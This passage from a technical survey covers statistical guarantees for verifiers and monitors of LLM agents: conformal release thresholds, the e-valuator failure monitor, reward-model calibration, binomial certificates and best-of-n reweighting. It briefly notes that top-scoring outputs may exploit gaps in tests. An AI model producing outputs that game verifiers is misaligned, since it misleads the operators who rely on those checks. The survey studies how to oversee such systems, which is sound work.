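where n counts all calibration runs. With n = 100 and α = 5%, it allows four accepted failures. If only three of the 100 runs fail, the rule accepts every run, so its false-release rate is 100% even though its own guarantee holds. An operator who expects harder tasks later should therefore prefer the rule based on failed runs.

Opoku and Banahene also count a run as failed if the agent relied on an unsupported document or a wrong tool result, even when the final answer looks acceptable. They prove that controlling visible errors in the final answer does not by itself control these earlier failures, so the labels must count them as failures for whole-run calibration to control them.

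### What has to stay the same

The generator, prompts, verifier, feedback and step limit must be the same in calibration and deployment, and the failed tasks must come from the same population.

Calibration runs must continue to the step limit, even after a very high score. No threshold exists yet to determine when a run should stop, and a run that ends early may miss its highest score. If an engineer calibrates at α = 10% on five-step runs but allows ten steps in deployment, the false-release rate can rise to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, when the scores of wrong candidates are independent. A run may end early only for reasons that would also end it in deployment, such as the generator stopping on its own.

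Releases must also leave later tasks unchanged. For example, a coding agent may release programs into a shared repository that later tasks build on. During calibration it released nothing, so every run started from a clean repository. In deployment, one false release can make the next tasks harder and the agent's failures on them more convincing.

Evidence for the rule is weaker outside these conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on familiar robot tasks and then monitors unfamiliar ones, where it describes exchangeability as only approximate. It supports the transfer empirically, by showing that successful runs had similar failure scores on both kinds of task. Opoku and Banahene extend their theory to drift by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones, but they must also assume a limit on how much the risk can change as runs drift away from the calibration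 data.

### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues use the run's maximum for the opposite purpose, to stop an agent when its run is likely to fail. Their null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm is a flag on a successful run, and power is the share of unsuccessful runs that the monitor flags. Calibration therefore uses the maxima of successful runs. The same technique works for a release rule if one swaps the two classes and calibrates on failures.

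E-valuator converts the verifier's scores up to step t into a density ratio, Mₜ, before applying a threshold. Mₜ is the probability density of those scores among unsuccessful runs divided by their density among successful runs. With the true densities, Mₜ is the e-process that grows fastest, on a logarithmic scale, when the run is going to fail.

The densities are unknown, so e-valuator estimates the ratio with a classifier. At each step, a logistic regression predicts the probability g that the run will succeed, given its scores so far. If π is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

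Mₜ = [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)].

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, Mₜ is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6.

The alarm threshold can be set to 1/α using Ville's inequality, which would need no calibration data if the ratios were exact, or to a quantile of the run's maximum. For the quantile, the engineer splits the labelled runs into two parts, fits the classifiers on one, computes the highest Mₜ of each successful run in the other, and uses a high-ranking one of these maxima as the threshold. E-valuator chooses a somewhat higher rank than the k above so that the bound holds for the particular calibration set with a stated confidence. This requires more labelled runs.

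The quantile threshold remains valid even if the classifiers are inaccurate, because the estimated ratio is a scoring function fixed before calibration. The classifiers' accuracy affects only the power.

One of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. A tool-calling agent answered the questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the chance of success after each tool call. The results at α = 0.5 were:

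| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator, quantile threshold | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| E-valuator, Ville threshold | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The recalibrated verifier corrects its estimated chances of success to match observed frequencies, then flags a run when its estimate drops below α. It missed the target by 11 percentage points. Sadhuka and colleagues give an artificial example of how far this approach can go wrong. A perfectly calibrated verifier outputs 0.005 on 99% of runs and 0.5 on the rest. In 100,000 runs, 495 successful runs would score 0.005 and 500 would score 0.5, so flagging every run below 0.01 would flag about half of the successful ones.

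At α = 0.5, the quantile threshold's false-alarm rate came close to the permitted level, and the threshold lost little power. The Ville threshold was conservative, as expected for runs that averaged only 4.7 steps. On MedQA's medical questions, where runs averaged 2.4 steps, its false-alarm rate was only 0.045 at the same α. This α is a very loose target, though, since it lets the monitor flag half of all successful runs.

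The experiments also provide little evidence about changing conditions. Each one randomly split a single dataset into 20% for calibration and 80% for testing, so exchangeability held by design.

The savings from early stopping were modest. On MATH problems, the unmonitored model had an accuracy of 58%, and e-valuator reached 50% with 81% of the tokens. The raw and recalibrated verifiers needed over 95% of the tokens to reach 50%. Giving up 8 percentage points of accuracy to save about a fifth of the tokens is worthwhile only if computation is scarce.

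In the earlier chess example, the null hypothesis was that White would win, and the chess engine Stockfish scored the position after each move. Games often lasted more than 50 moves. The Ville threshold produced too many false alarms at low α, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratios. The raw and recalibrated verifiers exceeded their false-alarm targets by more than the Ville threshold did.

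In the December 2025 version of the paper, Sadhuka and colleagues presented the Ville threshold first and the quantile as a way to gain power. In the May 2026 version, they present the quantile first, as a procedure that controls false alarms for any way of scoring a run. In the earlier abstract, listed for ICLR 2026, they describe a test that is valid "over arbitrarily long sequences of actions". They leave out that phrase in the ICML 2026 listing.

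For comparison, the May version also applies the quantile threshold to the raw verifier scores, without density ratios. This kept false alarms within the target on the three additional datasets (GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and AIME), with power equal to or lower than that of the full method. A team with few labelled runs can therefore skip the classifiers and use all its labels to set the threshold. A randomised form of Ville's inequality, which lowers the threshold at the last step, failed on two of the three datasets, again with estimated ratios.

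The most important limitation for release loops concerns restarts. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that an operator could resample or restart a run after an alarm, but warn that this may break the method's assumptions. If the system restarts, calibration has to treat all the attempts on a task as one run and take the maximum over all of them.

### Calibrating the reward model itself

Other methods apply conformal calibration to the reward model's predictions. They treat units smaller than a run as exchangeable, so their guarantees are harder to carry over to a release loop.

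*Know What You Don't Know* does this for process reward models, using training data from the completion check described earlier. A language model writes eight solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, then completes every partial solution eight more times. Fine-tuning trains the reward model to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a partial solution's chance of success instead of a single score.

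The low percentile is a cautious estimate for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability C takes log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) samples, rounded up. For C = 99%, that is 7 samples when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1, so an overconfident reward model leads to far too few samples. The formula gave only about one sample per MATH problem before calibration. With calibrated scores, it used 23% to 64% of a 64-sample budget, and accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower than with the full budget.

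The accompanying theorem assumes that pairs of a partial solution and its success probability are exchangeable, and that the reward model always picks a correct solution if the sample contains one. It leaves the predicted percentile unchanged and allows a larger error level that depends on the validation data, so a nominal 10th percentile may exceed the true chance of success more than 10% of the time. A standard conformal correction would instead lower the predicted percentile by an amount based on its errors on held-out pairs.

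Partial solutions cluster by problem, so the exchangeability assumption does not fit the data. Keeping one randomly chosen partial solution per problem would remove the clustering but discard most of the data.

The claim that the calibration holds up under shift rests on experiments rather than a proof. The reward model was trained on MATH problems and then tested on the harder AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025. Its mean squared error fell for all six language models, in one case from 0.41 to 0.07. Part of this gain is easy to obtain because most attempts on these problems fail. For the weakest model, the error fell from 0.194 to 0.003, but only 0.4% of that model's attempts succeed, so always predicting zero would do about as well.

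Repeated checking would still be a problem for a loop that released as soon as one of these cautious estimates looked good. The engineer can avoid this by using the fine-tuned score as the verifier in the whole-run rule and setting the threshold on new runs.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates reward models for use in GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the paper's example, a response that ignores a request for brevity gets a spurious reward of 20, which raises the average of its group of four to 9. A helpful response with a reward of 8 then falls below the average, and training discourages it.

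UARM has the reward model predict a set of quantiles and uses them to build an interval for the true reward. It calculates how wide the intervals must be from held-out ratings, with the same order-statistic formula as the whole-run rule. Responses with wide intervals have less influence on training.

Each exchangeable unit consists of a prompt, a response and the response's rating. If a new response is exchangeable with the calibration responses, the interval contains its true rating with probability at least 1 − α. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches this level for nearly every individual response as the calibration set grows, provided that the draws are independent, the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones, and the reward distribution has a single peak.

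Neither theorem covers training, which changes the model and therefore its responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. Their experiments are offline and measure how accurate the predicted rewards are on the half of the test responses with the least estimated uncertainty. UARM did best on all three datasets. Its R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.543 on HelpSteer and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.527 and 0.955 for the best competitor on each. These results support ranking responses by uncertainty, but they do not test coverage on the responses of a model in training.

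*Range-GRPO* (2026) addresses this gap by weighting the calibration responses so that those typical of the current model count for more. The weights are density ratios between the new responses and the old ones. If the engineer has to estimate these likelihood ratios, the guarantee again depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

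## How many labels a certificate needs and how to read it

The whole-run rule limits how often bad runs end in a release, but it does not limit selective error, the share of released answers that are wrong. An operator can bound selective error by issuing a certificate, which consists of a threshold and a statement, made with confidence 1 − δ, that the threshold's selective error is at most a target α. Confidence 1 − δ means that at most a share δ of possible calibration sets would lead to a threshold whose true selective error exceeds α.

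*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested how certificates perform when labels are scarce. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters wrote solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and five verifiers scored the solutions. The verifiers ranged from summaries of the model's token probabilities to a probe, a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. Each model had only 67 to 158 calibration problems, about as many as experts could grade by hand.

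### The exact binomial bound

The operator freezes the verifier, then labels a sample of outputs from the population the system will serve. The examples have to be independent draws, so Balaji used one solution per problem. For a release loop, an example can be a run's final candidate.

The operator chooses a threshold before seeing the labels. Of the m examples that score above it, e are wrong. If the threshold's true selective error is R, then e has a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of R at which the probability of e or fewer errors would be δ. The operator issues the certificate if this bound is at most α.

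A certificate needs the fewest labels when the sample has no errors. A threshold with a true error of α produces m correct examples in a row with probability (1 − α)^m, so the certificate requires (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. At α = δ = 10%, this takes 22 examples, because 0.9²² is just under 10%. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) gives the same figure, and 45 examples for α = 5%.

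Operators usually try several thresholds and keep the one that releases the most, which gives a lucky sample more chances to mislead them. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, G. The chances of a false pass then add up to at most δ, even though the thresholds share examples. The condition becomes (1 − α)^m ≤ δ/G, and taking logarithms gives what Balaji calls the certification floor:

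m ≥ log(G/δ) / (−log(1 − α)).

With α = δ = 0.10 and G = 20, the right-hand side is 5.298/0.1054, or 50.3, so the threshold needs at least 51 examples above it, all correct. The table shows the minimum number of examples above the threshold at δ = 10%.

| Target α | 1 threshold, no errors | 1 threshold, 1 error | 20 thresholds, no errors | 20 thresholds, 1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 18 | 24 | 34 |
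| 10% | 22 | 38 | 51 | 72 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 104 | 146 |

The operator has to label more examples than the certificate needs above the threshold, because only some score that high. If a threshold releases 30% of outputs, getting 51 examples above it takes about 170 labels. The number needed above the threshold also rises quickly with errors. If 5% of those examples are wrong, a 10% target with 20 thresholds requires about 195 of them, more than any of Balaji's calibration sets contained.

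The floor was restrictive for Qwen3-8B, which had 74 calibration problems and an error rate of about 9%. Even with the target set at that error rate, which releasing every solution would meet, the floor was 58 examples. The verifier had to keep all of the roughly seven wrong solutions out of the top 58, or 78% of the set. The three main verifiers earned a certificate on only 2% to 5% of random calibration sets.

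If no threshold passes, the operator has no certificate. The theorem in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) includes this outcome. Adding thresholds after looking at the labels voids the guarantee. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes a valid procedure that builds the list of thresholds from one set of decisions and tests them on another, but the certificate in its main text uses all 1,250 calibration decisions for both steps. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tries many thresholds without a correction, but it claims no finite-sample guarantee.

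A different bound would not help much with right-or-wrong labels, because the binomial test is the most powerful non-randomized test of a given threshold. Balaji compared it with two common alternatives on 21 combinations of model and verifier, and neither alternative released more outputs on any of them. Outputs with partial credit need other bounds, and the choice of bound matters more there. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) compared three such bounds on tasks that included extracting names and structured data. At strict targets, a bound built from betting arguments certified 80 configurations, while the standard Hoeffding bound certified 51.

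If the share μ of all outputs that are wrong exceeds the target α, some outputs must be withheld no matter how many labels are available. Even a perfect verifier, which withholds only wrong outputs, must withhold a share a for which (μ − a)/(1 − a) ≤ α. Kotte therefore gives (μ − α)/(1 − α) as the minimum share to withhold. With 24% of outputs wrong and a 10% target, that is 15.6%.

### Conformal selection with few known errors

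*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) offers an alternative for batches of outputs. It gives each new output a conformal p-value, which in the version Balaji tested is the output's rank among the known errors in the calibration set. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m p-values in the batch, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most αr/m, and releases the r outputs with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share of errors among released outputs at or below α.

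With n₀ known errors, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n₀ + 1). Releasing r outputs therefore requires αr/m ≥ 1/(n₀ + 1), which means

r/m ≥ 1 / (α(n₀ + 1)).

With 25 known errors and α = 10%, the right-hand side is 1/2.6, or 38.5%, so in a batch of 100 the procedure releases either at least 39 outputs or none. It cannot release only the ten best, no matter how far they outscore the known errors.

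A more accurate model makes this harder because the labels include fewer errors and the target must be stricter to improve on releasing everything. Suppose two teams each label 100 outputs and want to halve their error rate. If the first team's model is wrong 25% of the time, the team has 25 errors and a target of 12.5%, so its minimum block is 31% of the batch. If the second team's model is wrong 10% of the time, the team has ten errors and a target of 5%. Its minimum block would be 182% of the batch, so it can never release anything.

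In Balaji's tests, conformal selection released nothing in 74% of trials on average, even when α was set to the model's own error rate. It worked reliably only for the weakest model, which got about two thirds of the problems wrong and supplied 108 errors.

Adding errors from another source can make the p-values finer. In an example from *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026), adding 199 such errors to the 80 from a pilot study lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/81 to 1/280. This requires wrong outputs to have the same score distribution in both datasets.

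Another option is to replace each p-value with a random number from the gap just below it. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that this can preserve the guarantee and show that it can allow releases when the ordinary procedure cannot. But the random numbers must be independent of the scores, because giving the smaller ones to higher-scoring outputs can break the guarantee. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

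### Why a rare certificate deserves less trust

Suppose 1,000 teams calibrate with δ = 10%. The guarantee allows 100 of them, on average, to end up with a false certificate. If 800 teams receive a certificate, at most one in eight is false. If only 50 do, all 50 could be false. In general, a certificate can be false only if the procedure issues it, so

P(false | issued) = P(false) / P(issued) ≤ δ / P(issued).

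Balaji gives the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the data and has a 10% chance of certifying every output, and otherwise abstains. It is valid at δ = 10%, but every certificate it issues is false if the model's error rate exceeds the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case in which 40% of accepted outputs are wrong despite a 20% target.

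To see how often this happens with the binomial certificate, Balaji simulated scores for which the true error is known. Scores for wrong outputs came from one bell curve and scores for correct outputs from another. The distance between the curves set the AUC, the probability that a random correct output outscores a random wrong one. Balaji simulated 20,000 calibration sets for each of eight settings.

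At most 0.3% of all calibration sets led to a false certificate, below the permitted 10%. With an AUC of 0.82, 154 problems, an error rate of 16% and a target of 12%, the procedure issued a certificate 56% of the time, and 0.3% of those certificates were false. With an AUC of 0.76, 78 problems, an error rate of 22% and a target of 11%, it issued a certificate 0.4% of the time, and 69% of those certificates were false.

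The floor explains the second result. At an 11% target, a certificate needs 46 correct examples in a row, or 59% of the calibration set. In this simulation, a threshold that releases about that share also has a true error of about 11%. An issued certificate is therefore about as likely to be false as true, but when it is false, the true error is usually only slightly above the target. In seven settings, the median error under a false certificate was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, for example 12% instead of 11%. The remaining setting produced only two certificates, both false, with errors more than 50% above the target.

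On the real GSM8K data, with the target set to three quarters of the model's error rate, 15 of 21 model-verifier pairs received a certificate at most 10% of the time. For those pairs, the guarantee alone does not rule out that every issued certificate is false.

Conformal selection has the same weakness, because its average counts a batch with no releases as having zero error. If it releases something in only a quarter of batches, the average error in those batches could be as high as 4α.

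### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Many of the labels are needed because of the Bonferroni correction. Balaji avoids it with a fixed-sequence certificate, which takes its thresholds from the training data and tests them from strict to loose, each at the full δ. The procedure stops at the first failure and certifies the last threshold that passed.

The procedure can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first threshold in its order whose true error exceeds α. The calibration data don't affect which threshold that is, so the chance of passing it is at most δ, however many thresholds there are.

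The starting point matters because the strictest thresholds have so few examples above them that they fail even without errors, so starting there would end the procedure immediately. Starting at the first threshold that passes would make the starting point depend on the calibration data, and this version has no proof of validity.

Balaji instead starts at the first threshold expected to have at least c times the single-threshold floor of examples above it. With 154 problems, α = δ = 10% and c = 2, that is 44 examples. If the thresholds release 2%, 4%, 6% and so on of the training outputs, the procedure starts at 30%, or about 46 examples, where the test allows one error. With c = 1, a single error would usually end the procedure. The operator chooses c by simulation before calibration, using the verifier's AUC and the model's error rate on training data.

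With targets at three quarters of the error rate, the average release rate rose from 5% to 16%, counting trials without a certificate as zero. The chance of issuing a certificate rose from 10% to 28%. The release rate improved for all 21 combinations. Testing only the starting threshold gave an average release rate of 10%, so about half of the gain came from the choice of starting threshold and the rest from moving on to looser thresholds.

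The procedure still doesn't control the share of issued certificates that are false. In the simulated settings where it issued a certificate at least 40% of the time, 6% to 11% of the certificates were false, and that share grew as certificates became rarer. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a variant with several preset starting points that share δ, which makes it less dependent on a single start.

The same simulation can predict the chance that a certificate will be issued before anyone labels the calibration set. Its predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on average, but they ranked the combinations well. For a model with a 16% error rate and a 12% target, a verifier with an AUC of 0.76 usually gets a certificate with at least about 200 labeled problems, and releases half of all outputs with at least about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems are not enough to release half. Using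 a better verifier can therefore help more than labeling more problems.

### Choosing the tolerance after seeing the scores

The guarantee covers only a tolerance chosen in advance. If an operator plans to release at α = 10% and then sees a conformal p-value of 0.01, the guarantee does not cover a reported tolerance of 1%.

*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) measures the damage by size distortion. This is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1/α if the system releases a wrong output at the reported tolerance α, and 0 otherwise. For a fixed tolerance, keeping size distortion at or below 1 is the same as keeping the error probability at or below α. With 99 reference failures, the p-value of another exchangeable failure is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. If the operator always reports the p-value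 as the tolerance, the size distortion is about 5.2.

Their e-scores allow the operator to choose the tolerance afterwards. The verifier gives the new output a value f, where higher means more likely correct. For each of n calibration prompts, fᵢ is the highest value of any wrong response, or 0 if there is none. The e-score is

s = (f + f₁ + … + fₙ) / ((n + 1) · f),

and the operator can release the output at any tolerance of s or more. If n = 99, the fᵢ average 1 and the new output has f = 99, then s is 0.02.

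The reciprocal 1/s is n + 1 times the new output's share of the total. If the output is wrong and the prompts are exchangeable, every prompt has the same expected share, so 1/s has an expected value of at most 1 and is therefore an e-value. Since the operator cannot report a tolerance below s, the size distortion is also at most 1.

Dhillon and colleagues tested the method on step-by-step maths solutions and on responses with quality ratings. When they chose the tolerance to maximize size distortion, it was 7.2 to 9.6 with p-values in three experiments and 0.94 to 1.01 with the default e-score. However, e-scores released fewer correct responses when the tolerance could not exceed 1. They also don't make each reported tolerance accurate on its own. An operator who reports 1% in one case out of 100 could be wrong in every one of those cases without exceeding a size distortion of 1.

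For binomial certificates, whether the operator can choose a target after seeing the bounds depends on the procedure. With the Bonferroni correction and a fixed list of thresholds, all G upper bounds hold together with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the target, so the operator can look at all of them before choosing a target. The fixed-sequence procedure does not allow this, because the target determines where it starts and stops. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tuned thresholds for particular targets and warns that choosing whichever target happened to certify would void the guarantee.

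### Averages and groups

A certificate bounds the average error over all released outputs. If half of them are easy tasks with 2% errors and half are hard tasks with 18% errors, the average is 10%. A user with only hard tasks gets wrong answers 18% of the time, even if a 10% certificate is correct. If hard tasks grow to three quarters of releases, the average rises to 14% and the 10% certificate no longer holds.

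In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a change in question difficulty on multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% error target. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B's observed error exceeded the target in 47% of trials. Because they had defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold used, they repeated the test with difficulty defined by another model's score, and the error still exceeded the target in 31% of trials.

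The change in difficulty can account for only part of this, since the single threshold exceeded the target in 11% of trials even without any shift, against a permitted 5%. Salem and colleagues chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the selection, and they measured errors on a finite test set, where the observed rate can exceed 10% by chance. These are more likely causes of the excess than the small calibration set, which is their explanation, because an exact binomial bound is valid at any sample size.

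Setting separate thresholds for each difficulty group eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models under the shift. A guarantee that covers all groups at once also requires dividing δ among them. With five separate groups, 20 thresholds each and α = δ = 10%, this raises the minimum from 51 to 66 correct examples per group, or 330 in total. In Salem and colleagues' experiments without a shift, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of questions under their full method, down from 85%.

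Small groups may get no certificate. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) certified nothing at a 5% target with about 200 calibration documents. At a 10% target, its valid method released 3% of the fields, while a common shortcut without the guarantee released 11%.

### What to report

The invented entries below show what a report of a fixed-sequence certificate should state.

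| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Selective error at most 10%, with 90% confidence; target set before labelling |
| Evidence | 154 labelled tasks, one output each; 60 above the threshold, 2 of them wrong |
| Thresholds | 50 candidates and a starting point, all from separate training data |
| Release rate | 39% of outputs; the model's error rate without a threshold is 16% |
| Chance of issue | 45% in simulation, so up to 22% of issued certificates could be false |
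| Scope | One model version, prompt and task mix; one output per task, no best-of-n; no guarantee for separate groups |
| Labels | Two experts graded each output and a third settled disagreements |

Balaji also found errors above the target after moving certificates to harder benchmarks or adding best-of-n selection, so a certificate's scope matters. The source of the labels matters too, since a certificate bounds disagreement with those labels, including their mistakes. A certificate can also cover the release rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds the selective error from above and the release rate from below with a single confidence level.

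Operators can estimate their chance of getting a certificate by repeating the whole procedure on random splits of their data, as Wagner did 100 times for each model. Wagner's certificates limit how often a system answers unanswerable questions and how often it releases wrong answers to answerable ones. The smallest model received a certificate on 18 splits and Llama-3.1-8B on 68. Wagner then checked only the issued certificates against held-out data and found that at most one in 18 failed. Counting the splits without a certificate as successes would have lowered that failure rate to 1%.

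## Selecting outputs and tuning pipelines against the score

A certificate covers only outputs that the system produces in the same way as the calibration outputs. Operators often change the process afterwards to get higher scores. They keep the highest-scoring of several outputs, try new prompts and settings on the calibration set, or train the generator on the verifier's scores. All three favour high-scoring outputs, whether or not they are correct.

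### What best-of-n does to a threshold

For a single prompt, let F(s) be the share of the generator's outputs that score s or less. The highest of n independent outputs scores s or less only if all n of them do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. If the scores are continuous, differentiating this gives the density of the winning score. It equals the density for a single output multiplied by

w(s) = n · F(s)ⁿ⁻¹.

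With n = 32, this weight is 32 at the top of the score range, 23 at the 99th percentile, 1.2 at the 90th, and almost zero at the median. Half of all winners come from the top 2.1% of the distribution.

The effect of best-of-n selection on selective error depends on how many of the highest-scoring outputs are wrong. Suppose a threshold releases the top 30% of single outputs, of which 5% are wrong. If many of the top 2% exploit a gap in the tests, their error rate might be 40%, which leaves an error rate of 2.5% among the other 28%. Under best-of-32, the winner falls in the top 2% with probability 1 − 0.98³², or 48%, so the selective error rises to about 20%. If the top 2% contained no errors, best-of-32 would instead cut the selective error to below 3%, so a certificate for single outputs is compatible with either a rise or a fall.

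### Weighting the calibration scores

The same weights can correct the calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed weighted conformal prediction for cases where the input distribution changes but the relationship between inputs and labels does not. Best-of-n on one prompt meets this condition if we treat each output as an input and its correctness as the label. The selection uses only the scores, so a winning program that scores 0.9 is as likely to be correct as any other program for that prompt with that score.

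The method weights each calibration point by its likelihood ratio, meaning its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For best-of-n, that ratio is w(s). The conformal p-value of a new score s becomes

p = [w(s) + weight of the reference scores at least as high] / [w(s) + weight of all reference scores].

With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank formula. Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves p unchanged, so the ratios need to be correct only up to a constant factor.

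In an experiment on the noise of aircraft wing sections, Tibshirani and colleagues deliberately shifted the test inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals then covered only 82.2% of the test cases. Exact weights restored average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between repetitions because the weighted method relies mostly on a few heavily weighted points.

A common rule of thumb for this loss is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For best-of-n, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), so m calibration outputs have an effective sample size of about m(2n − 1)/n². With n = 32, 200 outputs have an effective sample size of 200 × 63/1,024, or about 12.

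The table shows the effect for a prompt that the generator never answers correctly, with 200 reference scores, all from wrong outputs. The smallest p-value is about n/(200 + n), for a new score at the top of the range. That score has weight n, and the reference scores have a total weight of about 200.

| n | Effective size of 200 scores | Smallest p-value | Scores needed to reach p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
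| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 19 |
| 4 | 88 | 2.0% | 76 |
| 8 | 47 | 3.8% | 152 |
| 32 | 12 | 13.8% | 608 |

With n = 32, no output can pass even a 10% test, however high its score.

### Repeating the selection instead

Most operators have few outputs for each of many prompts and would have to pool them across prompts, which makes the weights wrong. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half are hard, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Among single outputs that score 0.75, 56% come from hard prompts. Among best-of-32 winners that score 0.75, more than 99% do, because the winner on an easy prompt almost always scores higher.

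If outputs scoring 0.75 are correct 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones, selection lowers the share of correct outputs at that score from 68% to 50%. Selection changes the relationship between score and correctness, and no weight that depends only on the score can correct for that. A weight based on each prompt's own F would be valid, but estimating the top of F takes many outputs per prompt.

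An operator who has generated those outputs can repeat the selection during calibration. For each calibration prompt, the system generates 32 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, and an expert labels only that one. These winners are exchangeable with deployed winners because the whole runs are exchangeable, so the unweighted methods apply. A test at the 5% level needs 19 wrong winners. Generating them takes at least 19 × 32 = 608 outputs, the same number as in the table, but far fewer labels. Repeating the selection also works with the binomial certificate, which cannot use weights.

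Weights are still useful when the operator has labels for single outputs and cannot get more, or wants to compare several values of n without labelling new winners for each. Even then, they are practical only for small n.

### Changes with known probabilities

The operator can sometimes calculate the effect of changes such as best-of-n and the feedback covariate shift described earlier, in which the new inputs depend on the old data. Ordinary likelihood ratios are not enough for feedback covariate shift. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that ratios for individual samples do not account for the dependence created when earlier observations determine the new distribution.

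In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that conformal prediction can in principle handle any dependence with a known joint density. The proof treats the m calibration points and the new point as an unordered set and weights each point by the probability that it arrived last. This is the total probability of the orderings that put that point last, divided by the total probability of all orderings. Under exchangeability, all orderings are equally likely, so every point gets a weight of 1/(m + 1).

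The general calculation is hopeless, since 20 calibration points and one new point have about 5 × 10¹⁹ orderings. But as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, the analyst needs only the ratios between orderings, and in feedback covariate shift most terms cancel. The unknown relationship between outputs and correctness appears in every ordering, so it drops out. If the first m points are independent draws from one distribution and there is a single round of feedback, as in the 2022 work on biomolecular design, the weight of point i is proportional to

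(probability of output i after feedback from all the other points) / (original probability of output i).

That takes m + 1 calculations, but further rounds of feedback require many more. With 100 initial points, an exact calculation involves about a million orderings for the third round and about 10²⁰ for the tenth. Prinster and colleagues derive practical algorithms for several shifts of this kind. In simulated protein design and active learning, these algorithms maintained their coverage, while the standard methods tested alongside them did not.

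Whether a language-model operator can compute the weights depends on how the feedback reaches the generator. If the system inserts calibration examples into its prompt, the operator can swap examples and recompute the probability of each output without training, provided the model's token probabilities are available. If the feedback works through fine-tuning, computing each weight requires fine-tuning a separate model. If an engineer rewrites the prompt after reading the failures, nobody knows which prompt the engineer would have written with one failure missing, so the weights can't be computed.

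Long outputs are a further obstacle, even when all the token probabilities are known. If a new prompt makes each token of a 300-token program 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole program is 1.05³⁰⁰, or more than two million. One calibration output could then outweigh all the others combined. Best-of-n is an unusually mild case because its ratio can never exceed n.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this problem by limiting the ratio. They start with a safe generator whose outputs they have labelled and an untested, optimised one. Their method caps how many times more likely any output can be under the deployed system than under the safe generator. As the cap rises from a very low value, the deployed system goes from reproducing the safe generator to approximating the optimised one. The method starts with a low cap and raises it, stopping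 before the weighted error estimate, with a conservative adjustment, exceeds the tolerance. The system then enforces the cap by rejecting some of the outputs it generates. If no output becomes more than four times as likely as under the safe generator, 200 calibration points still give an effective sample size of at least about 50.

The guarantee bounds the expected loss. It relies on smooth losses, a stable calibration procedure and an unchanged environment, and it requires both generators' output probabilities. An operator who has those probabilities can use the method to limit a change in the model before deployment. Prinster and colleagues warn against estimating the risk of every candidate generator and deploying the most aggressive one that looks safe, because this favours candidates whose risk estimates happen to be too low.

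### Selection that depends on the order of tasks

Sometimes the outputs are exchangeable but the rule for choosing among them depends on their order. For example, an operator might consider an answer for release only if its score is above the average of the previous 20. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) handles such rules with a permutation test. The test repeatedly shuffles the labelled tasks together with the new one, reruns the selection rule on each shuffled sequence, and keeps the shuffles in which the rule again selects the task in the final position. It then ranks the new task's actual score among the final-position scores from those shuffles.

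The new task's label is unknown, so the test is repeated for each possible label. An operator can release an answer when the test rules out "wrong" but not "correct". At most a share α of all selected answers are then both wrong and released. The selective error among released answers can be higher than α, because it is measured over only those answers.

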